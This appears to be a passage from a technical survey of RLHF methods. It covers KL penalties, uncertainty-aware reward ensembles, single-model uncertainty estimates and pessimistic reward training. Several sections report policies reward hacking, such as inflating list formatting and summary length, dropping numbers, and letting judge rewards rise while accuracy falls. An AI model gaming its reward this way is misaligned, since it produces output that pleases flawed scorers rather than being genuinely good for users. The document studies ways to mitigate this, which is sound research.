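Developers who train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers have treated the KL penalty differently. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open training recipes from 2025, dropped it. DeepSeek-V3.2 varied its strength by domain, and ProRL kept it but periodically updated the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) summarizes the argument for dropping the penalty, which is that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

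With a reward of 1 or 0, the closed-form optimum shows how conservative it is. If the reference solves a problem with probability $a_0$, the optimal policy solves it with probability $a$, where

$$\frac{a}{1-a}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{a_0}{1-a_0}.$$

The penalty therefore allows the odds of success to grow by the same factor on every problem. At $\beta=0.23$ the factor is about 80, which raises the success rate from 10% to about 90%, but from 1% to only about 45%. The penalty thus keeps accuracy furthest below 100% on the hardest problems, where a developer most wants progress. Dymetman suggests choosing a target accuracy and calculating $\beta$ from it, since the same $\beta$ leads to different accuracies for different starting models. To reach 90%, a model that starts at 10% needs a $\beta$ of 0.23, and one that starts at 50% needs 0.45.

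A checkable reward also weakens the other argument for the penalty, because a program that compares final answers is harder to fool than a learned reward model. The remaining reason to use the penalty is to retain pretrained abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without a KL term on math questions from the Open-Reasoner-Zero dataset and found other abilities nearly unchanged. Chen and colleagues got similar results without the penalty, except for Llama on IFEval.

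It is less clear that this holds for the largest reasoning models. Both studies used models of at most 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and made only one or two passes over the training prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues say that the behavior of frontier models is unknown. A long run can move the policy much further from its starting point, and refreshing the reference model, as ProRL does, lets it drift even further. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, greater distance caused forgetting during reinforcement learning. Math and coding benchmarks can't show whether a model has lost other abilities, because they test the skills being trained.

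### Variety when many answers earn full reward

Benchmarks that score a single answer can also miss a loss of variety. After training on checkable rewards, models often solve more problems than the base model on the first try, but sometimes fewer when both get many tries per problem. This happens because they have become better at their usual solutions but lost some of the rarer ones.

Dymetman traces the loss to the reward. When every correct answer earns 1, a policy that always gives the same correct answer has the same expected reward as one that uses every correct method. A KL penalty favors whichever policy is closer to the base model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the base model with its incorrect answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. In the example with methods P and Q, the filtered model uses 75% P and 25% Q. It keeps all the variety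 that is compatible with always being right, and its divergence from the base model is only $\ln(1/a_0)$.

Unpenalized reinforcement learning also finds this policy in the theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues, but that result depends on each round fitting the filtered answers almost exactly. Suppose instead that each response has its own adjustable score (a logit) and that training takes small gradient steps. The step for each response is proportional to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. With an average reward of 0.4, the score of method P rises by $0.3\times 0.6=0.18$ units and that of method Q by $0.1\times 0.6=0.06$. The ratio of P to Q, which began at 3 to 1, therefore grows, and it grows again in the next round because the next batch contains relatively more of P. Ordinary training favors whichever correct answer was already more common, and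 a KL penalty pulls the ratio back toward 3 to 1.

In practice the penalty may fail to do this, because a real model may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where the reward is 1 if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences qualify, and they make up 35% of the base model's samples. The policy being trained chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't check the last token against the first. Dymetman trained it by gradient ascent, starting from the base model, at several values of $\beta$, with these results.

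| β | Entropy (nats) | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. A policy with no memory of the first token can guarantee a match by copying each token to the next position, and a small $\beta$ weights correctness above closeness to the base model. Copying doesn't force the collapse onto one sequence, because a policy that mixed 000, 111 and 222 would also always be right. That mixture would stay closer to the base model and so score higher under the same objective, but gradient ascent failed to find it at small $\beta$.

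Dymetman points out that the same policy class contains policies much closer to the filtered model. One of them minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the filtered model to the policy, and so keeps every correct sequence reasonably likely. But it is right only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. The mixture of 000, 111 and 222 is always right but omits six of the nine correct sequences. A large language model can remember its first token, so it should face a milder trade-off between variety and accuracy, but it may still collapse. When Dymetman gave the policy enough memory to represent the filtered model exactly, gradient training at small $\beta$ still collapsed, because the early updates favored correctness so strongly that the policy narrowed before the penalty could have much effect.

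## Lowering the reward where the reward model is unsure

Pretraining text, weight averaging and on-policy data help a policy keep its abilities, but none of them corrects a wrong reward. For that, a developer can lower the proxy reward wherever the reward model is unsure and keep the KL penalty as a separate term. The objective then has two weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)-\lambda\,u(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

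Here $u(x,y)$ estimates how uncertain the reward of response $y$ is, and $\lambda$ sets how much reward the policy loses per unit of uncertainty. The optimal policy follows from the same algebra as before:

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;e^{-\lambda u(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The last factor can give different probabilities to two responses that are equally rare under the reference and have equally high scores. Changing $\beta$ alone cannot do this. For example, if $u$ is 0 for a well-tested response and 2 for an untested one, then $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.5$ make the tested response $e^4\approx 55$ times as likely as the untested one.

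In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, $u$ is 10 for C and 0 for the others. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.5, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.4 raises C's share from almost nothing to 32%. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, raising $\beta$ to 2.1 keeps C rare but cuts the share of B, the best answer, from 86% to 22%. So $\lambda$ controls which high scores the policy acts on, and $\beta$ controls how far it moves toward them. Changing $\beta$ rescales the reward and the uncertainty penalty together, so one unit of $u$ still offsets $\lambda$ units of reward.

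All of this depends on having a good estimate of $u$.

### Too few labels, or labelers who disagree

A response's reward can be uncertain because few people have rated similar responses (epistemic uncertainty) or because the people who rated it disagree (aleatoric uncertainty). Collecting more labels removes only the epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose labelers split evenly between two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the standard error of the estimated difference in reward after $n$ comparisons is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the chance that a labeler prefers the first response. With $p=0.5$, the error is 0.5 after 16 comparisons and 0.05 after 1,600. After 1,600 comparisons the labelers still disagree just as much, but the developer can be confident that the two responses deserve nearly equal scores.

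Pessimism about reward errors should be based on epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more labels can reduce. A penalty on disagreement among raters would lower the score of any response that divides people, such as a joke that half of them love. A developer may want that, but it's a decision about what counts as a good response, and collecting more labels won't remove the penalty.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures model uncertainty and preference uncertainty separately. Model uncertainty is the variance across several networks' estimates of an action's value, and preference uncertainty is the variance across annotators' ratings of that action. The method lowers the reward when either is high. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid puzzles and simulated robots, using simulated annotators. The tests did not include language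 models.

### Three rules for an ensemble

The most common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. Where the data pin the reward down, the models should agree, and elsewhere their scores should scatter. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores of $k$ models into one reward:

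$$\text{mean: }\;\bar r=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k r_i,\qquad \text{worst case: }\;\min_i r_i,\qquad \text{variance penalty: }\;\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k (r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

Suppose four reward models score two responses, and $\lambda=0.5$.

| | Scores | Mean | Variance | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 2.2, 2.0, 2.0, 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Response 2 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.25 |

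Response 2 has the higher mean reward, although one reward model scores it very poorly. Response 1 scores higher under the worst case and under the variance penalty. With $\lambda$ below about 0.29, response 2 would also score higher under the variance penalty.

These rules need scores on a common scale. Because the Bradley–Terry loss ignores added constants, two models can make the same prediction for every comparison and still give scores 5 points apart. These arbitrary offsets distort both the minimum and the variance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve this by adding a small multiple of $(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2$ to the training loss, which pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

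### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution $p$, which could be the scores of an ensemble. An adversary replaces $p$ with a less favorable distribution $Q$ and pays $\tau$ for each nat of divergence from $p$. The effective reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

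$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

To find the minimum, define $Q^*$ as the distribution proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\tau}$, which shifts probability toward low rewards. Taking logarithms and substituting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right].$$

The divergence on the right is zero when $Q=Q^*$ and positive otherwise, so

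$$\tilde r=-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right].$$

When $\tau$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and $\tilde r$ is the mean. When $\tau$ approaches zero, changes cost nothing, and the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score in the ensemble, which gives the worst-case rule. In between, expanding the logarithm gives

$$\tilde r=\bar r-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\tau^2}-\cdots,$$

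where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the rewards and $\kappa_3$ measures their skew. For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero. The variance penalty is therefore exact for normally distributed rewards, with $\lambda=1/(2\tau)$.

Response 2, with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 0, shows how far the approximation can be trusted.

| τ | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
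| 10 | 2.82 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | −5.75 |

At $\tau=0.2$ the variance penalty gives a reward far below the lowest of the four models' scores, so no weighted average of those scores could justify it.

The formula also supplies the step missing from the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty. For a response worth either 8 or −2, averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over the possible rewards gave an effective reward of 7.3 at $\beta=1$. Reversing the signs, with $\tau=1$, gives the same response −1.3.

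Hahami and colleagues then set $\tau=\beta$, so that the effective reward becomes

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

This removes a setting the developer would otherwise have to tune, but it links caution with closeness to the base model again. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients have distinct roles and need not be equal, and suggest $c\beta$ as a more general choice for $\tau$.

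The tie has practical consequences. For normally distributed rewards with mean $\bar r$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the optimal policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar r}{\beta}-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\right).$$

Halving $\beta$ doubles the effect of the mean reward and quadruples the effect of the variance. A developer who lowers $\beta$ because the task requires a large change in behavior therefore also gets a much more pessimistic reward. One who raises it to keep the policy near the reference gets a smaller penalty per unit of variance. At $\beta=0.01$, a value that worked well for Coste and colleagues, the tied rule sets $\lambda=50$, whereas they used values of $\lambda$ such as 0.1 and 0.5.

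A multiplier this large also magnifies errors in the estimated variance. With five models and normally distributed scores, the estimate is typically off by about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance form for small ensembles, because the higher terms are even harder to estimate. Their argument is theoretical and assumes that the spread of scores matches the size of the actual errors.

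### Ensembles with and without a KL penalty

Coste and colleagues ran the clearest early test of the two weights together, using open models to rebuild the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter model of human preferences labeled them. The researchers then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the labels. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the disagreement among real labelers.

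With best-of-N, using the worst case or the variance penalty led to no observed overoptimization, even at N = 12,500. Using the mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. All three rules gave a higher final gold reward than a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

PPO was harder to protect. The table shows how the ensemble rules and the KL penalty combined in the main experiments, which used 44-million-parameter reward models.

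| KL weight β | Single reward model | Worst case or variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | overoptimizes | overoptimizes less |
| 0.01 | overoptimizes | no overoptimization, with no notable loss of gold reward |
| 0.2 | no overoptimization, but much lower gold reward | gold reward at least as high as with a single model |

Stopping the overoptimization of a single reward model took a KL weight 20 times larger than the ensembles needed, and this lowered the policy's quality. Neither the KL penalty nor an ensemble alone could stop overoptimization with little loss of quality, but using a little of both did.

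The result is more impressive because the setup favored the KL penalty. The same supervised model generated the responses in the reward data and served as the reference for the penalty, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu$ were nearly the same. Even then, distance from the reference was a poor substitute for a direct estimate of uncertainty.

The ensemble's variance during training suggests why. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximized the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty with $\lambda=0.1$. Adding a KL penalty with weight 0.01 reduced this growth only slightly more. The policy had probably been finding responses on which the reward models disagreed, and the variance penalty largely prevented this.

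The noise also made the models disagree far more at the start of training. Conflicting labels, like missing ones, make a reward harder to learn, so an ensemble's variance does not cleanly separate the two.

Results were similar across a wide range of $\lambda$ and with either four or five reward models, but noticeably worse with three. The gains persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, almost as large as the policy. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later replaced the separate reward models with a single model that has several output layers, to save compute. It reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model with three output layers reduced overoptimization compared with standard PPO.

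The design's weakness is that one model produced all the true preferences and the noise was random. Human labelers also have systematic biases, such as a mild preference for longer answers, and every model trained on their choices can learn the same bias.

### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found that ensembles helped less. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models from different pretraining runs, while a finetune ensemble combines five from the same run.

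The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they diverged when used as optimization targets. Two models from different pretraining runs ranked a different response first out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run made the same mistakes and overrated the responses that the others scored highest.

Pretrain ensembles, whose reward models were pretrained separately, did better than finetune ensembles, whose models differed only in finetuning. For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-N using the largest reward models beat the supervised policy 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble. In reinforcement learning, a larger reward model also scored the outputs. Its scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose, most often with single reward models and least often with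 pretrain ensembles.

The plain mean of the scores usually did as well as any other way of combining them, and subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly only with smaller models. This weakens the case for using disagreement to identify responses to avoid. Most of the benefit came from averaging out individual mistakes, which makes the reward more accurate without penalizing disagreement.

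Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for reward hacking that pretrain ensembles failed to stop, and found it in all three tasks:

- Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original.
- Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed numbers, since a summary that claims less has less to get wrong.

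In each case, all the ensemble's members rewarded the same feature, so the ensemble did too. The researchers attribute this to ensembles underestimating uncertainty far from the training data, although they estimate it well near the boundary between good and bad responses. A policy can move to a region where every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no cleverer use of the scores can fix this. Suppose each model's error on a response is $c+\varepsilon_i$, where all the models share $c$ and the individual parts $\varepsilon_i$ are independent. Then

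$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}{k},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

Averaging the models' scores does not reduce their shared error $c$, and the disagreement between the models does not reflect it. Disagreement mainly measures the part of the error that averaging already reduces. No other function of the scores can reveal $c$ either, because the scores would be identical if the true quality of a response were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount.

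Adding models to the ensemble soon helps little. When errors have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, an ensemble of $k$ models is equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho=0.5$, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no ensemble is equivalent to more than 2. The remaining error also reduces quality more under heavier optimization. For errors with light tails, Afrin and Shihab give an upper bound on the quality lost in best-of-N that grows as $\sqrt{\log N}$.

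Detecting an error shared by all the models in an ensemble requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks answers. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because noise in its scores can't be distinguished from a shared error. Two outside measures whose errors are independent can distinguish noise from shared error.

Using models from different developers should make errors less correlated, but it may not be enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models judged solutions to grade-school math problems, and the reward was their average confidence in a "Yes" verdict. One judge was the policy itself, and the others were frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first and then declined while the reward kept rising. The reward didn't penalize disagreement between the judges, so the experiment doesn't show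 whether a variance penalty would have delayed the decline.

### Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

Keeping several reward models loaded during training takes a lot of memory, and when memory is fixed, each model must be smaller. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model.

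A reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding $e(x,y)$, and its last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. The embedding draws on everything the model learned in pretraining, but the weights in the sum come only from the preference data. To measure how well the data determine those weights, the method adds up the embeddings of all the responses in the reward data:

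$$M=\kappa I+\sum_{(x,y)\in D} e(x,y)\,e(x,y)^{\top},\qquad u(x,y)=b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^{\top}M^{-1}e(x,y)}.$$

$D$ is the reward data, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\kappa$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the scale.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, $\kappa=1$, and the data contain 99 responses at (1, 0) and 3 at (0, 1). Then $M$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of $0.1b$, and one at (0, 1) has $0.5b$. The uncertainty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of similar responses, as a standard error does. The formula uses the responses but not their labels, so disagreement among raters doesn't change how it ranks responses by uncertainty. Of the estimators here, it comes closest to measuring distance from $\mu$ rather than from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

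The proof that $u$ bounds the reward error, up to a constant, assumes an infinitely wide network. In experiments with 7-billion-parameter Llama models, $u$ rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, with roughly the same total size, tracked the gap less well, particularly on summaries.

The uncertainty estimate can still miss an exploit whose embedding is similar to those of the rated answers. If 8% of the rated answers are lists, a policy that writes lists half the time may not produce any single response that looks unusual.

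Zhang and colleagues also change how the penalty works. In place of a worst case for each response separately, their method, AdvPO, looks for one set of last-layer weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. It compares the policy with a set of acceptable reference responses, and the reward part of the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]-b\,\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g},$$

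where $g$ is the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of the reference responses. A single adversary can't make every response look bad in a different way, so this is less pessimistic than a penalty on each response. The KL penalty remains as a separate term.

GPT-4 and human raters compared the finished policies. On Reddit summaries, a per-response penalty using $u$ beat ordinary PPO by 50% to 30%, with the rest tied, and AdvPO beat PPO by 75% to 18%. Some of AdvPO's lead came from the reference responses. When PPO used them too, AdvPO won by only 55% to 39%. In assistant dialogues, where the reference responses varied in quality, AdvPO led the two versions of PPO by 11 and 10 points.

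A distributional reward model predicts a spread of rewards for each response. Suppose two responses have independent, normally distributed rewards whose means differ by 2. If the variances are zero, the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 88% chance that a labeler prefers the one with the higher mean. If the variances add up to 8, averaging the formula over the possible rewards lowers the chance to about 73%. A model can therefore learn variances from ordinary comparisons by increasing them where the labels are hard to predict.

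That also makes the variance hard to interpret. Labels are hard to predict when people disagree, so the fitted variance may mostly reflect disagreement among raters. It need not be large for a kind of response that never appeared in the comparisons. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) addresses this by basing its uncertainty on how much the reward distributions of different responses overlap. It reports better recognition of both kinds of uncertainty than earlier models, and less reward hacking when the uncertainty penalty is used in RLHF.

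*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives unreliable rewards less influence in GRPO. It calibrates its uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set the width of an interval. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward into a small number of non-negative factors to suppress biases that an ensemble's members would share, such as a preference for length. Both papers report less reward hacking than their baselines.

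### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure how unfamiliar a response is rather than estimating the reward's uncertainty. They adapt exploration methods that reward a learning system for visiting situations it can't yet predict, but lower the reward for unfamiliar responses instead of raising it.

The method takes the activations $T(x,y)$ in a hidden layer of the reward model and trains a small network $P$ to reproduce them on typical responses. The prediction should be good on similar responses and poor on unusual ones, so the error serves as the penalty:

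$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

Best-of-N then picks the response with the highest adjusted score. The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with N up to 512. The predictor was trained only on responses to GSM8K, so MATH-500 (harder math problems) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) test whether it transfers. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent at the best N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

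| Test | Reward only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. Accuracy at N = 512 rose steadily as the penalty's share of the score increased from 0 to 80%. Predicting the reward model's own activations also helped. Accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9% when the target was instead a randomly initialized network, as in the exploration method.

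Choosing the most familiar response without using the reward model (middle column) did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K, and better on the other two tests. Most of the improvement therefore came from preferring typical responses, and on the harder tests the reward model made the choice worse. In one example, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 responses was a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. Preferring familiar responses helps when a model's typical answer tends to be right, but it would also count against an unusually good answer.

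How well $u$ separates caution from closeness depends on the predictor's training data. Yu and colleagues sampled the typical responses from the base policy, as a convenient substitute for the reward model's training data. Their $u$ therefore measures distance from the policy that generates the candidates, using the reward model's features instead of probabilities. It can distinguish two equally rare responses, which a KL penalty can't. But it would flag a response that labelers had rated many times if the base policy seldom produced it. Training the predictor on samples from $\mu$ would fix that, if the developer has the reward data.

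### Comparisons from 2026

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty-aware reward models on accuracy and the quality of their uncertainty estimates, and finds that the best method varies from case to case. It doesn't train policies against these reward models.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compares AdvPO, an ensemble with a variance penalty, and a new method, SignCert-PO, with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that adds no caution about the reward. The table shows how often, in percent, a stronger model judged each method's responses better than human-written or other reference responses. The first four rows are for Reddit summaries.

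| Policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | Variance penalty | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaFarm | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

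The variance penalty lowered the win rate in all four summarization settings and raised it in both AlpacaFarm settings, a much worse record than Coste and colleagues found. One reason may be that Ono and colleagues split a fixed number of parameters among three smaller reward models, while Coste and colleagues used five full-sized ones. Size can't be the whole explanation, because larger reward models didn't help the ensemble with Pythia 1B. Several of the ensemble and AdvPO results also come from a single run.

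GRPO makes a response more likely only if its reward is above its group's average, so SignCert-PO targets reward errors that would move a response across that average. If $A_j$ is the reward of response $j$ minus the group average, and $h_j-\bar h$ is the same difference for the embeddings, the smallest change to the last-layer weights that reverses the sign has size

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

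The method multiplies each $A_j$ by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of error it guards against. Responses with a fragile sign lose influence, and those with $\Delta_j<\varepsilon$ push the policy in the opposite direction. This is equivalent to subtracting $\varepsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$ from $|A_j|$, so the more a response's embedding differs from the rest of its group, the larger $|A_j|$ must be for the advantage to keep its sign.

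SignCert-PO needs no ensemble or reward data and adds almost nothing to training time, but its measure of uncertainty does not reflect which responses labelers rated. It had the best result in five of the six rows. In the remaining row, Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, the best method was BSPO, which restricts the policy to responses that the data support.

Early stopping doesn't explain SignCert-PO's gain with Pythia 1B on summaries. Under Dr. GRPO, the gold reward peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats, and that peak was still below SignCert-PO's final gold reward.

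Ono and colleagues also varied the KL weight for this model. With $\beta$ at 0.005 or 0.01, SignCert-PO reached a higher gold reward than Dr. GRPO at the same weight. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both methods. As in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, caution about uncertain rewards raised the gold reward when combined with a small KL penalty but could not replace the penalty.

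## Training the reward model to be pessimistic

An uncertainty penalty corrects a reward model's scores after training, and it needs an estimate of how uncertain each score is. A developer can skip that estimate by training the reward model to give low scores wherever low scores still fit the comparisons.

The comparisons usually leave room for this, because many reward models fit them equally well. In the example with responses A, B and C, labelers compared A with B but never saw C. A reward model that scores C at 8 therefore predicts the labels exactly as well as one that scores it at −2. Pessimistic training looks for a reward model that fits the data and is as unfavorable as possible to the policy:

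$$\min_r\Big\{\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[r]\big)+w\,L(r)\Big\}.$$

$L(r)$ is the average Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, and $w$ sets how closely the reward model must fit them. The baseline $\nu$ is a fixed source of responses, such as the supervised model. Without the baseline, the reward model could lower the objective without limit by subtracting ever larger constants from every score, since this doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss.

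Suppose B won 88% of its comparisons with A, so that ordinary training scores B 2 points above A, and suppose the baseline is the reference policy. Pessimistic training puts B 1.3 points above A with $w=10$ and 1.9 points above with $w=100$. Lowering B's score further would make the model's label predictions too inaccurate. C has no labels, so lowering its score doesn't make the predictions worse, and it falls from 8 to the same level as B's.

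C's score stops falling once it ties with B's. Lowering it further wouldn't lower the best policy's score, but it would slightly lower the baseline's average score, because the baseline produces C 0.1% of the time. A policy trained on these scores has no reason to prefer B to C.

A KL penalty inside the maximum breaks the tie, and the solution then gives C the same probability as the baseline does. That probability is 0.1% if the baseline is the reference policy, and zero if the baseline contains only responses that labelers have seen. The reward data are therefore a safer baseline than the reference policy.

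### A supervised loss as the adversary

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that with the KL penalty included, the problem reduces to DPO with one extra term, so there is no need to train an adversary.

The reduction uses the closed-form optimum $\pi_r$ for each reward $r$. Its KL-penalized reward is $\beta\log Z$, and it satisfies $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Subtracting the baseline's average reward cancels $\beta\log Z$ and leaves

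$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

Writing the prediction loss in terms of the policy turns it into the DPO loss. Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed, the developer minimizes

$$w\,L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}[\log\pi(y|x)].$$

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss on responses from $\nu$. In practice, these can be the preferred responses in the dataset. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO).

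In a small example, the reference policy gives responses a, b and c probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so it reaches its minimum when b has zero probability, however the rest is divided between a and c. A policy that gives a and c 50% each is therefore optimal, even though c is the worst response and no labeler saw it. Adding the extra term, a supervised loss on a, moves all the probability to a.

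Changing $\beta$ in DPO would not have helped. As Liu and colleagues point out, it only rescales the gradient from each training pair, while the supervised term can change the gradient's direction.

The supervised term has the same form as the pretraining term that Ouyang and colleagues added to InstructGPT's objective. A developer could use both with separate weights, since the pretraining term protects old abilities and the supervised term protects against reward errors. But the supervised term still pulls the policy toward the preferred responses in the data, which discourages it from finding good answers unlike them.

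Liu and colleagues prove that the learned policy's true reward comes close to that of any policy the data cover well, with a gap that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof starts from a policy that is best when the reward model is chosen second, in response to the policy. Training reverses this order and chooses the reward model first. The two orders give the same answer only under conditions that include convexity, which roughly means that a mixture of two candidate reward models is also a candidate.

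Language models do not satisfy this convexity condition, because the average of two networks' outputs is generally not the output of any single network of the same design. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that without convexity the combined loss can fail to give such a guarantee. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to handle noisy labels and long-winded answers, and its theorem also assumes a convex set of reward models.

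A counterexample doesn't show that the method fails on real models, where results are mixed. Liu and colleagues report that RPO beat DPO on two series of 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models. Chen and colleagues started from a supervised Zephyr model built on Gemma and trained it on Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K, the preference dataset used for one of those series. Their pessimistic version of DPO won 5.50% of comparisons with GPT-4 after a correction for length, against 6.29% for plain DPO and 4.92% for the model before training. But their search over settings chose a supervised weight of only 0.00025, so the difference from plain DPO may be mostly noise.

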